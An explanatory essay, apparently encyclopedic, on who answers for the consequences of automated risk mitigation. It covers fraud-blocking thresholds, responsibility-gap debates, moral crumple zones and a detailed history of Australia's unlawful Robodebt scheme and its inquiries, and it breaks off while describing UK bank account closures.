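# Human accountability for the consequences of automated risk mitigation

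## Automated mitigation and the consequences it does not measure

Banks, online marketplaces, government agencies and technology companies use software to search large numbers of events for signs of trouble, such as a payment that looks like theft, a benefit claim that looks too high, an account whose owner seems to be planning violence, or a server that appears to be under attack. Automated mitigation is an action that software recommends or takes against a detected risk, such as blocking the payment, issuing a debt notice, banning the account or changing the server's settings.

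Automated mitigations often do what their designers intended, but they can also have effects that nobody built the system to measure. A customer whose payment fails may lose a flat, and an agency may turn out to have had no legal power to demand a debt. Effects like these, which appear later or elsewhere, are called downstream consequences. Human accountability for them concerns who must explain an action that software chose in an individual case, and who must accept a penalty or provide a remedy.

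### From detection to later effects

In a hypothetical case, a nurse sends £900 to a landlord as the deposit on a flat. She is using a phone she bought that day, and she has never paid this account before. The bank's software detects both facts, which are common to many past frauds, and a statistical model combines them with other data into a score of 0.06, an estimated 6% probability of fraud. The software blocks the payment because the score is above the bank's threshold of 0.01. The landlord lets the flat to someone else. The nurse complains, and three months later she moves her account to another bank. The fraud department's records show only the blocked payment and its score.

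*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide for company boards and managers, explains that automated decisions in lending, insurance and recruitment follow the same template. A learning algorithm finds patterns in past cases and produces a model, the model gives each new case a probability, and the organisation's objectives determine what happens at each probability.

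Fraud departments usually set two risk-score thresholds, as Deng (2026) describes in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* The software approves payments that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to an analyst. Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority or expertise. Human approval means that a person must accept the software's recommendation before it takes effect. Human oversight is the wider task of watching the system and being able to correct or stop it. Approval and oversight both depend on people resisting automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should make them doubt it.

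A system's objective shows what its builders chose to measure. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one from eBay. The software checks each payment before and after the card issuer authorises it, and it learns from a points formula that a language model wrote. For payments whose outcome is known, the formula gives +2 for stopping a fraud, −3 for blocking a legitimate payment and −2 for letting a fraud through, each multiplied by a weight for the payment's value. It has no separate term for a complaint, a breach of law or a buyer who never returns, so the weighted −3 is the only penalty for any harm a wrong block does to a buyer.

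### Consequences, accountability and liability

Downstream consequences are of three kinds, which can overlap. A compliance consequence is a breach of law, regulation or contract that the mitigation causes. A reputational consequence is a loss of trust among customers, regulators or the public. An ethical consequence is a wrong done to a person, such as unfair treatment or avoidable harm, whether or not it is unlawful. The nurse's contract may well allow the bank to stop any payment it suspects, in which case the block is not a breach. She has still suffered avoidable harm if the bank gave her no reason and no quick way to prove her identity. If she tells her colleagues, the bank also loses some trust.

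Accountability is the duty of a person or body to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose a penalty or remedy. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and it may fall on someone other than the person who decided. One can easily exist without the other. The bank could compensate the nurse without anyone explaining why the threshold was 1%. A manager might have to justify that threshold to a regulator or lose her job, yet owe the nurse nothing. An accountable owner is the named person who must answer for what an automated system does.

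### The cost-minimising threshold

The threshold in the nurse's case looks absurdly low, since a score of 0.06 means that the payment is probably fine. It follows from a standard rule. Let *p* be the probability that the risk is real. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, a harmless case that the system treats as a risk, and let C_FN be the cost of a missed risk. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. An organisation that acts will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

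(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < *p* × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the theory behind this rule and concluded that a bank can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the rule step by step. They also show that the assumption about correct decisions is harmless, because any cost or benefit of stopping a fraud can be subtracted from both of the costs that apply to frauds without changing any decision.

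Suppose that a missed fraud costs the invented bank £500, and that the bank records a wrong block as £5, the cost of a short phone call. The break-even threshold for blocking a payment is then 5 / 505, or about 1%, at which the bank stops 100 legitimate payments for each fraud. If complaints, lost customers and legal exposure raise the true cost of a wrong block to £50, the threshold rises to 50 / 550, or about 9.1%.

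The difference matters for payments that fall between the two thresholds. If there are 20,000 such payments and 4% on average are fraudulent, 800 are frauds and 19,200 are legitimate.

| | Wrong block recorded as £5 | Wrong block costs £50 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | about 1% | about 9.1% |
| Losses avoided on 800 frauds | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Cost of 19,200 wrong blocks | £96,000 | £960,000 |
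| Net result of blocking all 20,000 | gain of £304,000 | loss of £560,000 |

The bank's own accounts would show the gain. Even if the model's probabilities were perfectly accurate and the software had no bugs, the bank would still lose more than half a million pounds because someone entered too low a cost for a wrong block. The apparent gain disappears once a wrong block costs more than £20.83.

Elkan's credit-card example accounts for annoyed customers by assigning a $20 cost to refusing a legitimate payment, and he notes that costs need not be monetary. The example also sets the cost of approving a fraudulent payment equal to its size, so the probability of fraud needed to justify a block falls as payments grow. If wrongly blocking a payment costs £50, a £5,000 payment is blocked once the probability of fraud exceeds about 1%. Customers making the largest payments, such as house deposits,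 therefore face a block on the weakest evidence.

High rates of wrong blocks also occur with real payments. Qu and colleagues tested their system on payments from April to July 2026. At the setting that caught 90% of fraud by value, fraud made up 29.91% of the money flagged by the existing production model and 35.92% of the money flagged by the new system. In both cases, most of the flagged money belonged to legitimate buyers.

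### Why better cost figures leave part of the problem

Replacing £5 with £50 is an improvement, but the bank also has to know how many of its blocks are wrong, and it doesn't see how a blocked payment would have turned out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains this problem, known as selective labels, using bail and loans as examples. Nobody finds out whether a defendant detained before trial would have turned up, or whether an applicant refused a loan would have repaid it. Payment fraud usually comes to light when a cardholder disputes a charge, and a blocked payment produces no charge to dispute. Qu and colleagues had about 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes for training, and about 3.91 million blocked payments whose outcomes were unknown.

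Qu and colleagues' partial repair uses a newer risk score to judge payments that the old system blocked. Across three settings, it raised the share of flagged money that was fraudulent by an average of 6.83 percentage points over the production model. Measuring that share requires known outcomes, which blocked payments lack, so the gain does not show how well the method judges those payments. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that if the old system blocked people for reasons the newer scores do not capture, their method may pass on the old bias. They warn against treating its estimates as the truth.

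Deng proves a more general limit. No calculation from the records to date can guarantee a ceiling on today's error rate without an assumption about how far errors may have changed since the last known results. The same payments, scores, checks and returned results could exist whether the automated decisions still awaiting results are all correct or all wrong. Deng's remedy is to pick cases at random for a human check, whatever their score, and to state the assumption about change in advance. In simulations on three financial-crime datasets, assuming no change over time, this allowed automatic decisions on 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases. However, the checks use up analysts' time that automation was supposed to save, and the total review workload came to 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1%.

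Delays in learning the outcomes make this problem worse. Qu and colleagues waited until 1 September for the outcomes of payments made up to the end of July, even though disputed charges are a relatively fast signal. The nurse took three months to leave her bank, and a court may take years to rule that a practice was unlawful. A team that adjusts its threshold every month will count each of these harms as zero until it appears.

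The formula should minimise cost only among lawful actions. It should not count illegality as a cost, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any cost. Suppose a firm faces a £10,000 fine for an unlawful block and a 1% chance of detection. If it enters the expected fine of £100 as the cost, it has decided to break the law whenever a block is worth more than £100. Somebody has to establish which actions are lawful, often from facts that are not in the data, such as whether an agency had the power to act or gave proper notice.

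Reputational damage is also hard to price because it depends on how other people react. A thousand wrong blocks scattered across the country may pass without comment, but if a journalist discovers that most of the customers had foreign surnames, the same errors may lead to a newspaper investigation and a regulator's inquiry. The formula multiplies the number of errors by a fixed cost, but the reputational cost of each error depends on all the others.

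A faulty rule in software also applies to every matching case until someone stops it, whereas a clerk who misreads a rule gets one case wrong at a time, and a colleague may notice. If an update made the invented bank's software treat a popular phone model as a sign of fraud, 10,000 customers could have their payments blocked by lunchtime. An estimate of £50 per case would then be useless if it was based on scattered errors that a call centre could handle. Caetano and colleagues add that automation removes the discretion of front-line staff, who routinely catch cases where a rule makes no sense. Managers used to instructing people may also fail to state an objective as precisely as software requires.

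### The case for building more into the system

Designers can address much of this. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model an organisation's choice between giving a task to an employee and giving it to an AI system, and they include compliance and reputational risk in the cost of the AI. With those risks included, the employee may be the better choice even if the AI system is cheap to run. Engineers can also program limits. Deng's framework sets separate maximum error rates for approvals and blocks, and it returns cases to analysts when their scores fall in a range with too little evidence. A cap on blocks per hour would limit the harm from many faulty rules.

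Human judgement is a poor benchmark. Caetano and colleagues, who are critical of much automation, accept that there is ample evidence of bias in human decisions and of "noise", meaning that different people judge the same case differently. An organisation that never measures its employees' decisions may not know how good those decisions are. Doing nothing also harms people. Qu and colleagues point out that a missed fraud harms sellers and the platform, and in the invented example the bank should still block payments above 9.1% after correcting its figures.

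This reply works for harms that someone has already thought of, and it still leaves people to supply the important numbers. Banerjee and colleagues take the weights on compliance and reputation as given, and they leave out how accountability divides between humans and AI. In Deng's framework, the organisation's "risk owners" choose the error limits and the allowance for change over time. If they choose too small an allowance, the guarantee weakens by the shortfall multiplied by the average age of the evidence. Software can enforce such a limit very reliably, but others can still ask the person who chose it to explain the choice.

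### The dispute over a responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for the results. The dispute goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible for something only if they had control over it. Control requires that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that states what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results unless the machine does not behave as the manual describes, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

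Machines that learn while in use make it harder to hold anyone responsible for what they do. Matthias imagines an office lift that adjusts itself to traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a large sum is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, a problem he calls the responsibility gap, and that blaming someone anyway would be unjust.

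Another of Matthias's examples is much closer to automated mitigation. A program diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places with no senior pathologist. Its builders accepted more false positives to make missed cancers very unlikely, although a false diagnosis can cause a patient great financial, practical and emotional trouble. Matthias holds that the programmer did the best he could and cannot justly be held responsible for a false alarm, provided that people knew the program's limitations beforehand. He rejects having an expert confirm each diagnosis, since the program exists for places that have no expert. He also argues that supervision fails when a machine has information that its operator lacks or works too fast for a person to follow.

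The programmer in this example did control which kind of error the program would make more often. He could foresee that some share of patients would receive a false diagnosis, though not which ones. Matthias dismisses this statistical knowledge in a footnote because an average cannot rule out a particular error. That is a fair objection to blaming the programmer for one patient's misfortune, but he and the hospital still have to explain why that share of false alarms was acceptable and what help the patients would get. Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a warning about its dangers.

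Matthias's argument also covers less of automated mitigation than it may seem to. It is strongest for machines that keep learning in use, but Deng's framework assumes a fixed scoring model, and some mitigations follow a rule that a person wrote. Matthias also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. The law can make a company pay for damage that was nobody's fault, so an injured person can be compensated even when no one is to blame.

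Later philosophers have challenged the idea. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts the field into "fatalists", who think that nothing can close the gap, and "deflationists", who think that existing institutions can absorb the difficulty. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, by Tigard, denies that technology creates such a gap, and rejects both calls to halt AI and projects to bridge the gap. Kiener (2025) grants that the best-performing AI systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand, but argues that many people are responsible for the same harm, rather than no one. This describes a large organisation rather well. One team trained the model, a manager approved the threshold, and an executive cut the number of analysts, and the practical danger is that each of them will blame the others.

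Other writers disagree about whether a responsibility gap would matter. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, holds that such gaps need not be a problem even where they exist. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks such gaps are sometimes welcome.

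Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone deserves blame for a particular outcome, but accountability requires less than that. An organisation can name an accountable owner before it switches a system on, and that person can accept the duty to explain the system's results while knowing that she cannot predict each one. Matthias's worry about injustice is then much less serious if the owner has real authority over the threshold, the limits and the decision to stop the system, but it still applies in full if she does not.

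### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No indicator in the control room directly showed the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which remained full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had chosen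 to keep the reactor running.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where the main job is to monitor the automation. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its own readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so each correct movement set the warning off again. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. Elish attributes this focus partly to certification, which counts the autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. This leaves the pilot as the only part of the system that can fail.

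In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges.

Elish does not claim that the operators were blameless, since the plant's staff did shut off the pumps. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer. Not every failure produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians could not detect the malfunction except through patients' reports of pain, and the public heard about the accidents only after months of inquiry. Operators are more likely to be blamed when a disaster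 becomes public at once and they seem to have been able to prevent it.

Her evidence comes from a few famous accidents and their coverage, mainly in the American press. It concerns public blame, not legal liability, and doesn't show how often crumple zones form. The mechanism still applies to automated mitigation. Suppose the invented bank requires an analyst to approve each block. The analyst sees a score of 0.06 and has a minute before the next case. Other people chose the model, the threshold and the length of her queue. If a newspaper reports the nurse's story, the bank can truthfully reply that an employee reviewed the payment and approved the block.

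## Robodebt: unlawful debt notices and the officials who answered for them

The Australian government designed its Robodebt scheme so that, in most cases, no employee would check a debt before software sent a demand for payment. The scheme was meant to recover benefits overpaid to people who had under-reported their wages. Mortgage Business reported that it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The central calculation worked as its designers intended, but it had no basis in law, and government lawyers had questioned it before ministers approved the scheme.

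The Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, paid benefits and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and legislation.

### How the software raised a debt

Human Services had compared tax records with benefit records for years before Robodebt. When the records did not match, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the difference remained unexplained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme gives this account in its overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

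Robodebt used software to compare the income that benefit recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. It extended this check to 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, about 14 times as many as officers would have reviewed for those years. A letter told each recipient to go online and explain any difference. If the recipient did not reply, gave details that failed to explain the difference, or confirmed the employer's figure because it was correct for the year, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, which could be the whole year. This step is called income averaging. If the averaged amount was more than the recipient could earn before benefits fell, the software recorded an overpayment for that fortnight, and it could add a 10% penalty to the total.

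Human Services deducted the debts of current recipients from their benefits. Former recipients had to arrange repayment, and those who did not respond could face debt collectors or lose their tax refunds.

The burden of proof had moved from the department to the recipient. People had to document earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website advised them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Letters went to old addresses, or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. At that rate, roughly 520,000 of the planned reviews would end without a reply, and the software would calculate a debt from average income.

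The budget depended on removing staff. The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. The Department of Human Services counted a false debt as a saving if nobody contested it, whereas the invented bank in the previous section recorded each false positive as a £5 cost. A Senate committee pointed out in 2017 that the department recovered more money when people found it harder to prove what they had earned.

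### Why accurate data could not fix the calculation

Suppose that a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no wages. She correctly declares that she earned nothing while on benefits. Her employer correctly reports A$26,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose also that benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. The software then calculates a fortnightly overpayment of

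0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425

Over the 13 fortnights on benefits, the false debt is 13 × 425 = A$5,525. The penalty would bring it to A$6,077.50.

A man who earns A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights has the same annual income. If he claims benefits for the last 13 fortnights and hides his wages, he does owe A$5,525.

| | Woman who lost her job | Man who hid his wages |
|---|---|---|
| Income on the tax record | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
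| Income declared while on benefits | A$0 | A$0 |
| Actual fortnightly income while on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Debt from averaging | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |
| Actual overpayment | A$0 | A$5,525 |

The software has the same figures for both people, and the tax figures are accurate, so more reliable matching would not correct the woman's false debt. Precise employment dates would clear her, but they would not help a casual worker who is employed by one employer all year and works only in some fortnights.

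The Social Security Act 1991 based entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that people got support when they needed it. An annual total cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Even the man's debt lacked the evidence the law required until someone obtained his payslips or he admitted the earnings. The Royal Commission found other legal defects. The letters told people they had to respond without citing any power to compel them, and nobody seems to have considered what justified the 10% penalty, which required proof that the recipient had broken a reporting duty.

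The software also had faults. It sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and it counted earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Human Services paused the system in January 2017 to deal with operational problems, then resumed it with averaging still in place. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, studied error rates in the tax office's data from February 2017. A mistake in the data it received made the study of little use. Even with correct data, the study would have shown only how often the annual totals were right, and not whether officials could lawfully divide them by 26.

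### Who received the warnings

The first warning came before the scheme existed. In October 2014, Human Services described its idea to Social Services, which consulted its own lawyers. They were concerned that averaging income might be inconsistent with the legislation, which was based on actual fortnightly income. Policy staff added that an averaged debt might be wrong. According to the legal magazine LSJ, Human Services had made clear that it would develop the proposal alone.

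SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported that Social Services did not pass on the legal advice. But the advice's conclusion reached ministers in February 2015, when Human Services sent a briefing to its own minister, Marise Payne, and to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister. The briefing recorded Social Services' view that the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should work on the necessary changes.

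By 3 March the draft for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The plan still included 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission considered it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan no longer relied on averaging. A Cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March.

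Officials then ran pilots and a manual version of the scheme during 2015. They didn't properly evaluate either before launching the full online system in September 2016. By the end of that year the press was reporting on inaccurate debts and asking whether averaging was lawful. Recipients complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of government agencies. The Ombudsman asked Social Services for its legal advice, received misleading answers, and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law.

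Staff also objected. In February 2017 Colleen Taylor, a Human Services employee, became worried that someone was misleading the department's head, Kathryn Campbell. Taylor's email to Campbell, quoted in The Mandarin, described "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months" in how staff assessed income and calculated debts. The Northern Daily Leader, a regional newspaper, reported the Royal Commission's finding that Campbell was repeatedly uninterested in hearing about problems.

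Recipients who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous first-level decisions that rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. Human Services was a party to these appeals, so it knew when it lost. A ruling could cancel one person's debt without changing the software that generated the debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that both departments set up systems to identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level social security rulings.

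In 2018 Renée Leon, who had replaced Campbell at Human Services, questioned the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. By then Deanna Amato, a recipient, had a case in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government agreed to court orders accepting that her averaged debt was unlawful, five years after its own lawyers first raised the problem.

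### The money and the deaths

The government recovered more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people, according to SBS. In September 2019, Services Australia reported spending A$606 million on the programme and recovering A$785 million, an apparent gain of A$179 million. In May 2020, the government promised to refund 470,000 debts in full. Refunds of A$751 million turned the apparent gain into a large loss, even before compensation.

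The Royal Commission learned of at least three suicides resulting from the scheme and was confident there had been others, according to BBC's *Robodebt*. One of the dead was Rhys Cauzzo, aged 28. In the weeks before his death in January 2017, debt collectors sent him six letters and called him 13 times over a debt of about A$17,000. The New Daily (2023) reported that the department later reduced the debt to zero.

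After the press covered Cauzzo's death, senior officials tried to distance it from the department's processes. Alan Tudge, then Minister for Human Services, told Cauzzo's mother in a letter that the department had handled the case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively", the news agency AAP reported. The Royal Commission saw the officials' response as typical of executives who put controlling the public story ahead of fairness and legality. In 2020 Campbell denied before a Senate committee that the scheme had led recipients to kill themselves.

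### The Royal Commission and the disciplinary findings

Robodebt fits poorly with the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because its calculation did not learn and officials could predict its results. Inquiries had to establish who knew what, and when. A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a retired judge. Royal commissions can compel testimony but cannot convict or fine anyone. Holmes heard 115 witnesses and in July 2023 reported finding "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's legal weakness. In one chapter she referred individuals to the federal police, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a legal professional body, heads of departments and the agency that oversees public servants, according to Canberra Daily. She kept that chapter sealed to avoid prejudicing later court cases.

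Campbell accepted at the hearings that the Cabinet document was likely to mislead, but called her failure to correct it an oversight. Holmes thought such an oversight would have been extraordinary for someone of Campbell's seniority. The Northern Daily Leader reported Holmes's conclusion that Campbell had stayed silent because she knew that Morrison wanted the proposal and that it could not produce the promised savings without averaging. The Defence Department, where Campbell then worked, suspended her without pay in July 2023, and she resigned the next day.

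The Australian Public Service Commission completed its disciplinary investigation in September 2024. It found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times in total. It named Campbell, with 12 breaches, and Leon, with 13. Some who were still employed received fines or demotions, and nobody was dismissed. Leon replied that she had ordered averaging to stop while ministers delayed, and that the government removed her soon afterwards.

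Campbell and Leon had both left the posts in which they committed the breaches, so publicity was the main sanction available. The Royal Commission had already recommended a clear legal power to investigate former agency heads and issue a formal disciplinary declaration against them.

### The anti-corruption investigation

The National Anti-Corruption Commission began work in July 2023, days before it received six of the referrals. In April 2024 it decided not to act on them. It later explained that it was unlikely to find new evidence and that five of the six people already faced disciplinary investigations. More than 1,200 people complained about the decision.

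The commission's independent Inspector examined how the commission had reached this decision and found that its head, who had declared a conflict of interest involving one of the six, had mismanaged that conflict through a mistake of law or fact. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals and decided in February 2025 that all six needed investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out this history and the results. A deputy commissioner with no conflict of interest ran the investigation, which heard from the six and 33 other witnesses over 35 days of private hearings. The commission published her report in March 2026.

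| Person | Role at the time | Subject of the referral | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, Human Services | The Cabinet proposal | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, Social Services | Answers to the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | Answers to the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
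| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, Human Services | Legal advice in 2017 and 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell | Secretary, Human Services | The Cabinet proposal, a request for legal advice and a consultants' report | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison | Minister for Social Services | The Cabinet proposal | No corrupt conduct |

In 2015, Withnell told two Social Services officials that the new system would not involve averaging, although he knew it would. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead the Cabinet committee as well, because colleagues might by then have persuaded him that no new law was necessary. It accepted that the circumstances might reduce his moral culpability.

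Wilson left the 2014 legal advice out of Social Services' first reply to the Ombudsman. The second reply contained three statements she knew were misleading. They amounted to a claim that Human Services had changed its plan since the advice was written, so the lawyers' objection no longer applied. Wilson told investigators that she had believed the scheme did not involve averaging.

The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors for possible offences, one of which carried up to five years in prison. It can find corrupt conduct on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Witnesses must answer the commission's questions, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them. The findings against Withnell and Wilson depended on admissions they had made in such answers, and the commission thought a jury would be left with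 reasonable doubt without them.

The Royal Commission had judged several people more harshly than the later investigation, which cleared them. Its sealed chapter stated that Campbell had told PwC consultants not to deliver a report that her department had commissioned and later paid for in full. When investigators asked PwC for records of any such instruction, the firm produced eight documents, but none recorded one.

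The sealed chapter also questioned whether Morrison knew that the Cabinet document was misleading, and called part of his evidence untrue. He had testified that officials told him averaging was an established practice when a recipient did not respond and no other evidence existed. The anti-corruption investigation concluded that he had relied on departmental advice. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said that the outcome cleared him of misleading Cabinet and supported his evidence about averaging. The Royal Commission's overview acknowledges that officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but says they did so in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement, whereas Robodebt applied it automatically.

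The corruption findings against Withnell and Wilson were for deceiving other officials. Nobody was found corrupt for demanding money without legal authority. Anti-corruption law requires dishonesty or a breach of public trust, so it does not cover an official who carelessly runs an unlawful system while believing it to be lawful. The public service's code of conduct also requires care and diligence, which helps explain why the disciplinary investigation made findings against more people. Many people shared responsibility, as in Kiener's account. Human Services misinformed Social Services, the departments gave Cabinet a misleading proposal, and the minister could say he had relied on their advice.

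### Who paid

The victims received most of their money through the courts and from public funds. In November 2020, as a class action was about to go to trial, the government agreed to a settlement without admitting liability. The Federal Court approved it in June 2021, and Justice Bernard Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". Press reports valued the settlement at about A$1.8 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. The new money was A$112 million, or about A$280 for each of roughly 400,000 people before lawyers' costs.

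The court approved that settlement before the Royal Commission uncovered what officials had known. After the disciplinary findings of 2024, the victims' lawyers challenged the settlement and sought compensation for the newly revealed misconduct. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, more than four times the original compensation, subject to the court's approval. The inquiries therefore helped the victims, although they led to no prosecutions and the officials paid none of the compensation themselves.

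### The promised law on automated decisions

In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions in public services. Under this framework, people affected would have a clear way to seek a review, departments would explain in plain language how they used automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. Publishing the rules might well have exposed Robodebt early, because a welfare lawyer who saw an instruction to spread annual income evenly across the year would have recognised the problem.

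A second recommendation was to consider creating a body to audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use. An audit limited to those criteria could have improved Robodebt's website but missed its main defect, which was that the scheme was unlawful. Other recommendations deal with legality more directly. Cabinet proposals would have to state whether they need new legislation, include any legal advice on that question, and say whether the government's own solicitor agrees with the advice. Departments and their staff would have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman.

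Services Australia records that in November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's numbered recommendations, either fully or in principle. The 56 do not include the Commission's unnumbered proposal to repeal the rule that exempts Cabinet documents from freedom-of-information requests. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, by March 2026 the government had implemented the changes to the budget process and to the way agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

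Reform of the general law on automated decisions was slower. The Attorney-General's Department began a public consultation in November 2024. In March 2026 the responsible ministers, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, responded to the anti-corruption findings in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*. They repeated that the government had accepted the recommendations and promised to table the sealed chapter, but they announced no bill on automated decisions. The two recommendations on automation also do not require an agency to name in advance an official who will answer for a system.

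Protection for staff who speak up also remains in dispute. Taylor received a national honour in 2024 for her efforts to expose the scheme. Two years later, another Services Australia employee alleged that she had been mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*).

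## Banks that freeze or close accounts after a financial-crime alert

Banks usually involve an employee between the software's first alert and the closure of an account, whereas Robodebt's designers took staff out of most decisions. But the customer may never find out what the bank suspected or who decided. Banks in the UK ended 453,230 customer relationships in 2024/25 mainly because of financial crime, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). The Authority supervises British banks' defences against crime and their treatment of customers.

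The law requires banks to look for money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income. A bank can face a large fine if its controls are too weak. Controls that are too strict can cut lawful customers off from their wages and savings, and some groups may suffer much more than others.

### From an alert to a closed account

Suppose a plumber's account normally receives about £3,000 a month. In one week, eight relatives send him a total of £12,000 towards his father's funeral abroad, and the next day he sends £11,500 to the undertaker. Criminals often move money through other people's accounts in the same way, so the bank's software looks for accounts that receive money from several new senders and pass most of it on within two days. The plumber's account matches this rule, so the software opens an alert for an employee to review. Some systems instead calculate a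 score and open an alert if it is above a threshold.

An analyst reads the account's history and may ask the plumber about the money. She can close the alert or escalate it to the bank's nominated officer, who decides whether to report a suspicion to the National Crime Agency. Software can hold a single payment before anyone has looked at it, but staff usually decide whether to freeze a whole account for longer. They have a strong legal reason to freeze it, because under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff who suspect that money is criminal can commit an offence by moving it without the agency's consent. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it refuses, the money stays frozen for up to 31 more days, and a court can extend that period.

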